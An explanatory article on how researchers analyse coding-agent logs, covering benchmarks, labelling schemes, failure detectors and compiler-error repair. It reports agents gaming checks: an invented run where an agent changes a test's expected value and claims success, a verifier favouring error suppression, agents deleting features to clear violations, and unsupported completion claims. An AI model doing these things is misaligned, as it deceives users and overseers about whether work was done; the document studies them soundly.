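# Analysing coding-agent trajectories: what compile-and-debug logs show about competence and failure

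## What does a coding agent's log record?

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model works on code by using tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, converts some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test, and returns the results to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the work ends. Well-known scaffolds include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and the open-source OpenHands. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a trajectory is the ordered log of a run.

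Researchers read trajectories to learn what a final score leaves out, such as where the agent looked, what it did after an error message, whether it tested its own change, and when it stopped. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly that they are always studying a model and a scaffold together. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, how much output those tools return, and how long the run may last.

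### One cycle of work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle works in Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call (such as a request to list the files in a directory) or a message to the user. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A message without a tool call ends the loop.

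On a bug-fixing task, the agent usually reads some code, edits it, compiles it, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again, until it stops or reaches an iteration limit. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied agents including RepairAgent, which had a limit of 40 iterations, and OpenHands, which had a limit of 100. Because of these limits, a log can end in the middle of a repair.

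Bouzenia and Pradel write a trajectory as a sequence of triples:

*T* = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

One study represents each step of a run as a triple (t, a, r), where t is a thought (the reasoning the model writes down), a is an action and r is the result of that action. The text a tool returns, such as compiler output or a test report, is also called an observation. The study's sample of 120 runs by three agents contained 2,822 steps, about 23.5 per run.

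What counts as a step depends on the agent's scaffold. Terminus 2, a deliberately minimal scaffold, gives the model only a terminal window. The model answers each time with a structured reply that has separate fields for analysis, plan, commands and whether the task is complete (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*). Codex instead offers several tools, including a shell and a planning tool. Two logs of the same work can therefore differ in length for reasons unrelated to its quality.

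Error messages are the observations that matter most for debugging, and some contain more information than others. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. If the code breaks the rules of the language, for example by using an undeclared name, the compiler produces no program and reports an error, normally with the file and line. A runtime error occurs when the program builds and starts but halts partway, for example because it tried to open a missing file or divide by zero. An assertion is a line in a test that states what a piece of code should produce. It fails when the code runs but returns a different value. Many test frameworks implement a failed assertion as a kind of runtime error, but the distinction is still useful when reading a log. A failed assertion's message typically gives the expected and actual values but not the location of the mistake, which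 may be anywhere in the code that led to the value, or in the test.

### An invented run

In the invented log below, the task is to make the C function `parse_duration` return 5400, the number of seconds in ninety minutes, when given `"90m"`. The existing function handles only seconds, and the repository already contains a test for the new case.

| Step | Written reasoning | Action | Observation |
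|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to see how the function reads units. | Open `duration.c` | The function accepts the unit `s` and returns -1 for anything else. |
| 2 | I will add a case for minutes. | Add `if (unit == MINUTE_UNIT) return value;` | File saved. |
| 3 | Check that it builds. | Compile | `error: 'MINUTE_UNIT' undeclared` |
| 4 | The constant has no definition. | Add `#define MINUTE_UNIT 'm'` | File saved. |
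| 5 | Build again and test. | Compile and run tests | Build succeeds. `test_minutes: expected 5400, got 90` |

From here the run could go on in two ways, both equally invented.

| Step | First continuation | Second continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reasoning: "The function returns minutes, not seconds." The agent changes the new line in `duration.c` to `return value * 60;` | Reasoning: "The input is 90, so the expected value in the test is wrong." The agent changes 5400 to 90 in `test_duration.c` |
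| 7 | The agent compiles and runs the tests. All pass. | The agent compiles and runs the tests. All pass. |
| 8 | Final message: "parse_duration now supports minutes." | Final message: "parse_duration now supports minutes." |

A script that only counted events would get the same result from both logs: eight steps, three edits, one compiler error, one failed assertion, and a passing test run just before the end. The closing messages also match. The logs differ only in the content of step 6, and a reader needs the task description to know which edit was right. The task requires 5400, so the second agent removed the evidence of the bug without fixing it.

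A reader can also check each thought against the observation before it. The thought in step 4 fits the compiler error, but the one in step 6 of the second continuation does not fit the task. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled such links by hand across their sample. One of their labels, misinterpretation, covers cases like an agent concluding that the bug is fixed after a test fails.

Logs leave other things out. In the first continuation, the agent might have chosen the factor of 60 because a minute has 60 seconds, or because dividing 5400 by 90 gives the number needed to pass the test. The edit would be identical in either case. The written reasoning suggests the first explanation, but whether such reasoning reliably describes how a model arrived at an edit is a separate research question. Neither log contains a test result for an input such as "1.5m", because neither agent ran such a test.

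Commercial scaffolds add further gaps. The Codex history that Bolin prints contains a short summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so outside readers can read only the summary. When a conversation grows too long, Codex also replaces earlier items in the model's input with a condensed, partly encrypted list. A reader with the complete log therefore cannot assume that an early compiler message was still in the model's input at step 200.

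### Hidden tests and the benchmarks that use them

In either continuation, the agent can finish with a confident message and a passing test run, so something outside the log has to determine whether it solved the task. Anthropic likewise distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state the run leaves behind. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the database. Coding benchmarks determine the outcome with hidden tests, which the agent cannot access and the benchmark's software runs after the agent stops. If the hidden tests for the invented task also call `parse_duration("90m")` and expect 5400, the first continuation passes and the second fails. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks for which its final code passes the hidden tests.

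Much of the research on trajectories uses *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The developers' fix, called the reference patch, edits 33 lines on average, in codebases that average 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the task. To grade a run, the software restores the original code, adds the developers' tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The patch must pass all of them, including at least one that fails without a fix and passes with the reference patch, and others that check that existing functions still work. It need not resemble the reference patch, which matters when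 a study uses the reference patch to judge where an agent should have looked.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks in that subset that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the subset. In one task, from the code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails with the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'" before any assertion in that file runs. The log of such a run could show careful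 work throughout and still be labelled "failed".

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling software, configuring systems and training models. Each task in version 2.0, according to Pi and colleagues, has a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with the necessary files), a set of tests and a worked solution. The benchmark changes quickly. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 89 tasks in version 2.0 (November 2025), 74 new ones in version 3.0 (July 2026) and 66 in version 4.0 (August 2026). Scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Terminal-Bench lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Version 4.0 allows eight hours per task, a limit that frontier models rarely reach. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score on version 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, at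 67.2%.

### Two successful runs on one task

Even when the hidden tests are sound, a pass gives little information about how the run went. One SWE-bench task, pytest-7982, involves a bug in the Python testing tool pytest. Starting in version 6.1.0, pytest no longer followed symbolic links (directory entries that point to another location) when it searched for tests. The developers' fix, *Merge pull request #7982 from bluetech/symlink-collect*, changes one line of source code.

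In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) use their log-comparison framework, TraceProbe, to compare two runs on this task. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 reached a targeted fix in 10 steps, with no failed actions. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, with the model GLM-5 took 49 steps, repeatedly failing and recovering. Both patches passed, so the runs count equally toward their agents' resolve rates, even though the difference would matter to a developer who had to pay for the runs or wait for them.

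This pair of runs does not show that Opus 4.6 is the better debugger. The scaffolds differ as well as the models, and there is only one run on each side, though the same agent can behave differently from one attempt to the next. Shu and colleagues' full set of runs on the 500 Verified tasks is better evidence for the general point. Within the same scaffold, OpenCode, Opus 4.6 resolved 71.4% of the tasks and GLM-5 resolved 71.6%, but the median run took 17 steps with Opus 4.6 and 33 with GLM-5.

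Comparisons between scaffolds need more care because the result can depend on whether steps or tool calls are counted. Codex with GPT-5.4 looks slightly quicker by steps, with a median of 24 per task against 27 for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, but slower by tool calls, with 41 against 25.

The ten-step run is also ambiguous, because the fix for pytest-7982 is public and the model may have seen it in training. An agent may go straight to the right line because it remembers the fix or because it works it out quickly. OpenAI tested whether three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had seen SWE-bench Verified tasks in training, and found that each could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some of them. Occasionally the written reasoning shows that a model is remembering. On a task from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a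 parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2".

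## How are logs turned into data that can be compared?

A reader can compare the two pytest-7982 runs by eye, but comparing thousands of runs requires a common format because scaffolds write their logs differently. For example, Claude Code may split one model response across several entries that OpenCode would keep together. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* gives scaffolds one JSON-based way to record messages, tool calls and results. But a shared format doesn't record whether a given `grep` command counts as searching, or whether running it was sensible at that point. Researchers add such labels by hand, by fixed rules or by turning the log into a graph, and some use a language model.

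### Labelling by hand

For each of three agents, Bouzenia and Pradel drew 40 runs at random, about ten of them successful. RepairAgent had worked on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, and AutoCodeRover and OpenHands on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. After converting the logs to thought-action-result triples, they sorted the actions into eight categories: explore, locate, search, reproduce (write a test that shows the bug), generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. One author labelled the actions that a script could not, and discussed doubtful cases with colleagues. They excluded the roughly 8% of actions that fitted no category.

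Each run then becomes a string of categories, and a script can count every sequence of four categories. Successful RepairAgent runs alternated between generating fixes and exploring or explaining, while failed runs more often generated one fix after another. Failed OpenHands runs had more unbroken stretches of exploring and searching than successful ones.

The slower part of the work was labelling how neighbouring pieces of a log relate, such as whether an action carries out the thought before it or whether the next action uses the last result. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled about 14,000 pairs using open coding, which means they built their list of labels as they read. The table gives four of the labels as percentages of the relevant pairs, with successful runs before the slash and failed runs after it.

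| Label | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action does not match the thought before it | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 4.8 |
| Agent repeats the same action unchanged | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 7.3 |
| Result has no influence on the next action | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| Thought misinterprets the result before it | 4.0 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

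Mismatched actions, repetition and ignored results were all more common in failed runs for all three agents. In Bouzenia and Pradel's figures, misinterpretation was more common in failed runs only for OpenHands, and by half a percentage point, although they write that it occurs more often in failing runs.

A single mismatch can add many iterations to a run. On the bug Compress_13, RepairAgent had a correct patch at iteration 6, tried to refine it, and submitted an empty fix by mistake. The run continued to iteration 38.

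The samples are small, however. AutoCodeRover's runs averaged six steps, so its 0.0% mismatch rate in successful runs is based on roughly sixty pairs. Run length also distorts some comparisons. A mismatch occurred in 12 of 30 failed RepairAgent runs and 1 of 10 successful ones. But the failed runs averaged 40 iterations (the agent's limit) against 22 for the successful ones, so they had more chances to contain a mismatch. The per-step rates are closer, at 1.4% and 0.8%. The failed runs may also have had harder tasks.

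### Measuring agreement between annotators

Labels like "misinterprets" depend on judgement, so a second annotator might label the same log differently. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators judge whether the action matches the thought in 100 steps:

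| | B: mismatch | B: match |
|---|---|---|
| **A: mismatch** | 5 | 5 |
| **A: match** | 5 | 85 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 steps, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. Each labels 10% of steps "mismatch" and 90% "match", so the agreement expected by chance is *p*ₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If the two labels had been equally common, with 45 agreed cases of each and the same ten disagreements, *p*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch, 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 "substantial", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, calls its categories arbitrary. This matters for trajectory research because many of the interesting labels are rare. When only 3% of actions are mismatches, two annotators can agree on nearly every step and still disagree about most of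 the mismatches.

Published agreement scores are fairly high. In *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), seven annotators sorted 200 steps into four broad phases and reached 0.933 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two people. Finding the step that caused a failure seems to be harder. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for that label, from a random 15% of runs that two people annotated. *Failure as a Process* (2026), whose annotators marked when failed runs went wrong, reports 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. However, both annotators reviewed the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have made their labels more similar.

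### Fixed rules: TraceProbe

Fixed rules remove the disagreement because they always give the same log the same labels. Shu and colleagues applied TraceProbe to 2,500 runs, with one run per SWE-bench Verified task (500 tasks) in each of five settings. Three of the settings used OpenCode, each with a different model (GLM-5, GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6). The other two were Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6.

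TraceProbe first assigns each step one of nine action types: file read, file write, search, command, sub-agent spawn, plan, navigate, fetch or reason. It also records the target, such as a file path or a search query. Each action then gets an effect label:

- *survived*: a write that persists to the end of the run
- *reverted*: a write that a later write to the same file replaces
- *failed*: an action that did not succeed
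- *justified*: a read or search of a task-relevant file, or a validation command such as a test run
- *off-anchor*: a successful read or search outside the files that the reference patch changes
- *recorded*: a successful action that does not touch the code, such as updating a plan
- *reasoning*: a step with no action

The `parse_duration` log shows how these labels work. We assume that the reference patch changes only `duration.c` and that one write replaces another only if it changes the same line.

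| Step | Action type | Effect if the agent corrects the code | Effect if the agent edits the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `duration.c` | file read | justified | justified |
| 2. Add `return value;` | file write | reverted | survived |
| 3. Compile | command | failed | failed |
| 4. Add the `#define` | file write | survived | survived |
| 5. Compile and test | command | failed | failed |
| 6. Edit code or test | file write | survived | survived |
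| 7. Compile and test | command | justified | justified |
| 8. Final message | reason | reasoning | reasoning |

Shu and colleagues also compute a "harmful ratio", the share of non-reasoning actions that failed or that the agent later reversed. The run that corrects the code scores 3/7, because step 6 replaces the faulty line from step 2. The run that edits the test is worse but gets a better score, 2/7, because it leaves the faulty line in place. Shu and colleagues state that effect labels describe what happened to an action, not whether it was correct.

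Detectors are exact rules that use the labels to find patterns that might signal trouble. The table lists the eight that need no language model, with the share of resolved and failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in which each pattern occurred. The last two columns show what Shu and colleagues call the outcome link, for Verified and for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which they ran the same settings (266 Python tasks, 1,330 runs). The Verified values match an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the pattern in a resolved run divided by the odds of finding it in a failed run. A value below 1 means the pattern is more common in failed runs.

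| Detector | Rule | Resolved | Failed | Link, Verified | Link, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 consecutive reads or searches with no write or validation between them | 41.1% | 56.1% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Re-read churn | Same file read at least 3 times within 10 actions, with no write to it between | 34.0% | 44.7% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Tool oscillation | At least 2 read–write–read cycles on one file where the write failed or was reverted | 5.0% | 8.8% | 0.55 | 1.34 |
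| No final validation | No recognised validation command that comes both after the last source edit and within the last 5 actions | 63.2% | 58.2% | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| Unsupported completion claim | Final text contains "fixed", "done" or "resolved", with no successful validation after the last source edit | 7.6% | 9.5% | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Shell over tool | Shell command such as `cat` or `grep` where the scaffold offers a dedicated tool | 15.0% | 14.9% | 1.01 | 0.88 |
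| No structured plan | At least 5 writes with no earlier use of a planning tool | 9.1% | 13.3% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Redundant search | Same query at least twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | 0.83 | 1.19 |

Search loops have the most stable link to failure. The links for re-read churn and missing plans have the same direction on Pro as on Verified but are weaker, while those for tool oscillation, unsupported claims and redundant searches reverse. The link for missing final validation also reverses, since it was slightly more common in resolved runs on Verified and in failed runs on Pro. The rule for missing final validation flags even an agent that tests its last edit and then takes six more actions, perhaps to delete temporary files.

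Shu and colleagues call the detectors clues for inspection, not predictors of failure, and the run counts support this. Of the 2,500 runs, 685 failed. About 1,130 runs contained a search loop, and 34% of those failed, compared with 22% of the runs without one. Predicting failure from a search loop would therefore be wrong about two thirds of the time.

Task difficulty may explain some of that gap, since search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones. Results from other detectors vary with the scaffold. On Pro, 49.6% of Claude Code runs had no structured plan, compared with 0.4% of OpenCode runs, although both scaffolds used Opus 4.6 and had similar resolve rates. Shu and colleagues chose several thresholds, such as ten actions for a search loop, using Verified, so the Verified figures are not an independent test of those thresholds.

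### Aligning two runs

None of the eight detectors would fire on either version of the `parse_duration` run, so TraceProbe has to compare the two versions to find the difference. It looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of matching actions that appear in the same order in both runs, with gaps allowed. If one run reads A, searches, writes A and tests, and another reads A, writes A, writes B and tests, the longest common subsequence is read A, write A, test, which leaves the search and the write to B unmatched.

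A program can find the length of this list by filling in a grid. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the length for the first *i* actions of one run and the first *j* of the other, with *L* = 0 when either number is 0. Then:

- if action *i* matches action *j*, *L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1
- otherwise, *L*(*i*, *j*) is the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1)

Two actions match only if their types, targets and effect labels are compatible. In the invented runs, the edit to `test_duration.c` has no match because the run that corrects the code never writes to that file. TraceProbe calls this pattern scope drift, meaning writes to files that the reference run or the reference patch does not change. Alignment therefore identifies the right step, but it cannot distinguish a harmful edit to a test from a useful one.

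Shu and colleagues aligned failed runs with successful runs on the same task and classified the differences by file selection, edit stability (such as quick rewrites) and completion behaviour (such as unresolved dead ends). When OpenCode and Codex both used GPT-5.4, file selection differed in 95.0% of these pairs, but the rate was also 93.0% when the comparison was not restricted to failed runs. The difference therefore explains little about failure, because the two scaffolds usually lead the model to different files anyway. With Opus 4.6 in OpenCode and Claude Code, the rate was 38.5% for failed runs and 18.6% in general, so the difference in files is somewhat informative about failure in that case.

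The choice of reference run also affects the results. When Shu and colleagues replaced their fixed reference with the shortest successful run on each task, the verdict on file selection changed in under 1% of comparisons, but the verdict on edit stability changed in 22.1%. AgentLens addresses this by merging at least five successful runs on a task into one branching reference, so a new run can match any known route to a fix. Only 47 of its 60 tasks had enough successful runs, so this method excludes tasks that agents rarely solve.

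### Milestones

TraceProbe also records when a run first reaches each of five milestones. Three depend directly on the files in the reference patch: the agent first reads one of them (M1), first writes to one (M2), and has written to all of them (M3). M4 is the first passing validation command, and M5 is the first justified action. Both `parse_duration` runs reach M1 and M5 at step 1, M2 and M3 at step 2, and M4 at step 7.

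In the real runs, agents nearly always found a relevant file. Depending on the setting, they read one in 97.8% to 99.8% of runs and edited one in 91.8% to 95.8%. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 edited a relevant file in 91.8% of runs but resolved only 64.2% of tasks, so at least 27.6% of its runs edited a relevant file and still failed. Many failures therefore came from what the agent changed rather than which file it opened. Function-level alignment shows that when a failed run diverged from a successful one in the functions it worked on, it typically did so about 20 steps before the failed run ended.

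M4 is harder to interpret. Only 1.4% to 4.4% of runs reached it, yet about 38% of runs had a recognised validation command near the end. The rule for recognising a pass is probably much stricter than the rule for recognising a test command. Most of the final patches passed the hidden tests, so the agents' own tests probably did not fail often enough to explain the gap.

### Checking the rules themselves

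A rule-based parser labels actions consistently, but its labels can still be wrong. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, checked the parser they had applied to 143,209 runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent GitHub issues. They showed 500 actions to six language models and used a label as the reference when at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference for 82.4% of actions on the basic kind of operation, 77.0% on whether the target was a test file, and 68.8% on whether a change created, edited or deleted something. These figures measure agreement with the models rather than accuracy, because the models may share errors.

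Badertdinov and Golubev also checked whether differences between agents could be run-to-run variation. They took 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had resolve rates within one percentage point of each other, and compared them on six measures, including the number of actions and of test runs. The agents differed on at least three measures in 96.7% of pairs. When one agent's runs were split in half, the two halves differed that much in 0.78% of cases. The rules are therefore good enough to show that two about equally successful agents work differently, even though many individual labels are wrong.

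Two reasonable sets of rules can also label the same command differently. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes*, an analysis of runs on SWE-bench Pro from October 2025, counts running `pytest` as verifying whenever it occurs. Under its rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically started editing 35% of the way through a run and GPT-5 at 50%. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels a command according to what came before it, so running `pytest` counts as locating the bug before the first edit and as validating the fix after an edit. An analyst who uses nilenso's rules will therefore find more verification early in a run than one who uses Liu and colleagues' rules on the same log.

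### Graphs and phase strings

Liu and colleagues turned 4,000 runs into graphs. Each distinct action becomes one node, and arrows show the order of the actions, so repeating an action creates a loop. Other arrows connect directories to the files inside them and show when an agent wandered around the project. The graphs are far smaller than the logs. For nearly the same set of runs, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, report an average of 35,664 lines per log and about 35 nodes per graph.

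A graph can be reduced further to a string of phases: L for localisation, P for patching and V for validation, with a subscript for repeated steps. On the Django task django-10973, SWE-agent (an open-source scaffold) produced L₅P₅LPV with the model Devstral-small and L₆P with DeepSeek-V3. Both runs resolved the task, but the second string shows that the agent never ran a test after its edit.

Phase strings lose a great deal in return. If compiling counts as validation, the `parse_duration` run that corrects the code becomes LPVPVPV. The other run becomes LPVPV₃, because Liu and colleagues' rules class any edit to a test file after the first patch as validation. An agent that changes the expected value to make a test pass thus appears to be checking its work with particular care. The graph has no separate nodes for written reasoning either, so it contains no trace of the thought that the test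 must be wrong. (Jyu and colleagues' viewer lets a user click through to the original text.)

A person labelling the log by hand would catch this immediately, since the thought in step 6 contradicts the task description. But Bouzenia and Pradel had to judge about 14,000 pairs to cover 120 runs, while Liu and colleagues' program processed its 4,000 runs in under four minutes. Liu and colleagues used both methods. They first searched a 15% sample of their graphs for suspicious shapes, such as large loops and long stretches in one phase, and then read the flagged runs. They confirmed nine wasteful patterns in the localisation and patching phases, including repeated failed edits to one file (183 in a row in one run). They judged none of the patterns flagged in the validation phase to be wasteful.

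## What do agents do with compiler errors?

In step 3 of the invented `parse_duration` run, the compiler reported that `MINUTE_UNIT` was undeclared, and adding one line fixed it. Compiler errors are easy to find because the compiler detects them without a test and normally gives the file and line, but an edit can remove the error message without repairing the program.

### What a compiler message contains

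A compiler message gives a location and describes the broken rule, sometimes with notes about related code. The location is where the compiler detected the conflict, but the mistake may be elsewhere. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) gives the example of a C function call whose argument has the wrong pointer type. The compiler reports the call, but the fix is to change the variable's type in its definition. In an example from *PhantomRun* (2026), which covers embedded software, the code declares a function as returning nothing and later defines it as returning an integer. A compiler normally reports such a conflict at the definition, which it reads second, but the fix changed the declaration.

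One mistake can also produce many messages. If five functions used `MINUTE_UNIT`, the C compiler GCC would report five errors, and a single `#define` would remove them all. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) includes a real log of this kind. A ten-year-old project used two constants that a newer version of the image-processing library OpenCV had renamed, and the compiler reported errors in two files. The agent replaced the old names in both files, and the project compiled.

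The last message in a log can be the least useful. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a file-ownership problem prevented a command from downloading part of the source code, and the build then stopped with "No rule to make target 'install'". An agent that reads only the final line will look for a missing build rule, when the solution is to fix the ownership problem and download the code.

*Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) reports a November 2026 test of whether models can find the cause of a failure from a log. The log came from a scientific workflow, and its last error was a symptom of an earlier failure. Claude Opus 5.5 named the earlier failure as the cause, as did 8 of 21 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The test was a single task, so it shows that many models can miss the cause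 but not how often they do.

### The repair loop and how it goes wrong

In most scaffolds the model decides when to compile, so an agent may never start the repair loop of compiling, reading the messages and editing. If it edits a file and finishes without compiling it, it gets no compiler messages about that edit.

An agent can also fix only some of the reported errors. In a run from *Opera* (2026), the TypeScript compiler reported two errors in one file at step 37. The agent fixed the first at step 38, then searched the code for the definition of a list of constants. When it compiled again, the second error remained. A second model, acting as a critic, explained how to fix it, and the file compiled without errors by step 51. *Opera* describes the agent as drifting away from the second error, but that error involved the same list of constants, so the search may have been part of an attempt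 to fix it.

A third mistake is to silence the error message. *Mid-Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes several actions and a verifier, also a model, picks one. In one example, a test suite failed with a TypeScript error, and two of the proposed actions were meant to make the test tool ignore that error code. The verifier scored one 3 and the other 9 because only the second used a valid setting. Its rationale was that the agent could not edit the test files, so suppressing the error was the only option.

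Suppressing a compiler error is sometimes the right choice. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript projects. If an agent cannot fix a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a comment that suppresses the error, and it marks real bugs for a person to review. A separate check compares the program's output code before and after each edit. A reader who finds a suppressed error in a log therefore has to check whether the agent gave a sound reason for it.

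Agents also get rid of errors by deleting the code that contains them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested for this in November 2026 with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The error messages came from a project-rule checker sold by Wynter's company, not from a compiler. Each model had 125 runs on code changes with planted violations. Haiku removed the new feature along with the violation in 19 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17. When the checker also reported deleted files, the counts fell to 7, 2 and 0.

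One planted defect left four function calls without a newly required argument, and the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of its five runs. Sonnet and Fable gave the argument a default value, which repaired all four calls.

### How often errors remain in the final patch

Du, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Trellis*, measured how often agents introduce compiler errors and leave them in place. They ran three open-weight models (Nemotron 3 30B, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 4 31B) in OpenCode, on C, C++ and TypeScript tasks from two multilingual benchmarks similar to SWE-bench. The ranges below cover the three models:

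- Of the runs that produced a final patch, 24–37% introduced at least one compiler error.
- Of those runs, 30–74% still had a compiler error in the final patch.
- Of the runs that ended with an error, 17–38% contained at least one error in a file that the agent never compiled afterwards.

Multiplying the first two ranges gives an estimate that between 7% and 27% of final patches have a compiler error. The third range implies that agents failing to run the compiler accounts for only a minority of these cases. In at least 62% of the runs that ended with an error, the agent had compiled every affected file after breaking it. The error message was probably in the log, but the agent either didn't try to fix the error or tried and failed.

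Successful repairs also take time. Du and colleagues define a repair window as the stretch from the edit that breaks a file until the file compiles again. In the `parse_duration` run, the window opens at step 2, when the agent uses the undeclared name, and closes at step 4, when it adds the definition. The agent produced an average of 1,900 output tokens (units of text) per window with Gemma, 5,200 with the larger Nemotron and 11,500 with the smaller one. The average time ranged from 93 to 207 seconds. In runs that contained a repair window, repairs took 15–27% of all tokens and time, depending on the model.

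These figures are deliberately low. Du and colleagues counted only successful repairs, and within those only the steps that dealt directly with the broken file after the agent had detected the error.

Over half of the fixes changed one to five lines, and in 40–60% of successful repairs, changes inside the originally edited passage were enough to make the file compile. *PhantomRun* similarly reports that most compilation errors in embedded projects needed changes to at most two lines. So an agent can take several minutes and use thousands of tokens to make a two-line fix.

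### What earlier checking changes

Trellis, the system that Du and colleagues built, passes each edit to the compiler while the model is still writing it. When the compiler reports an error, Trellis goes back to an earlier point, such as the end of the previous statement, and the model rewrites the code from there. Trellis chooses the restart point with the least expected work. If further attempts seem likely to take too much work, it returns control to the agent and adds the remaining errors to the tool's output.

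Trellis deliberately tolerates some compiler errors, because an agent may call a new function in one edit and define it in the next, and the code will not compile in between. An error in the middle of a log can therefore be a normal stage of a larger change, and counting such errors would make a careful multi-file edit look worse than it was.

The table compares OpenCode without and with Trellis on 318 test tasks, with five runs per task. All figures are percentages.

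| Model | Changed files that compile | Full builds that succeed | Tests passed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 84.4 → 94.9 | 66.2 → 73.5 | 61.2 → 68.0 | 11.2 → 12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 88.4 → 93.9 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 65.8 → 68.9 | 21.6 → 21.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3 → 98.9 | 77.8 → 79.5 | 73.4 → 75.4 | 31.3 → 32.6 |

The improvements in compiling, building and passing tests are statistically significant for all three models, but the changes in resolve rate are not. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and most of these patches still had other faults once the code compiled. With Trellis, 98.9% of Gemma's modified files compiled, but Gemma resolved under a third of the tasks.

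To isolate the effect of rewriting, Du and colleagues also resumed runs of the smaller Nemotron model from points where Trellis had started a repair, with rewriting either on or off. Rewriting raised the share of files that compiled from 73.9% to 81.8%, while the resolve rate went from 12.5% to 11.7%. For these models, then, compiler errors waste effort and spoil some patches, but they are not the main reason tasks fail.

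### Fixes that compile and are wrong

In *ComBench*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) examined the difference between a fix that compiles and a correct one. They collected 200 real build failures from four large C and C++ projects: the encryption library OpenSSL, Bitcoin, the database RocksDB and the compiler toolkit LLVM. For each failure, they found the developers' own fix, rebuilt the original environment, and confirmed that the build failed without the fix and succeeded with it. Declaration errors, such as a missing or conflicting name, were the most common type, with 85 cases.

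The models, all from 2025 or earlier, worked in one of two settings. In the single-shot setting, a model received the error messages, the failing file and every file that the developers' fix changed, and had to produce a fix in one reply. In the agentic setting, it received only the error log and worked in OpenHands for up to 100 iterations, searching the code and compiling as it chose. Human reviewers then judged whether each fix that compiled also kept the intended behaviour.

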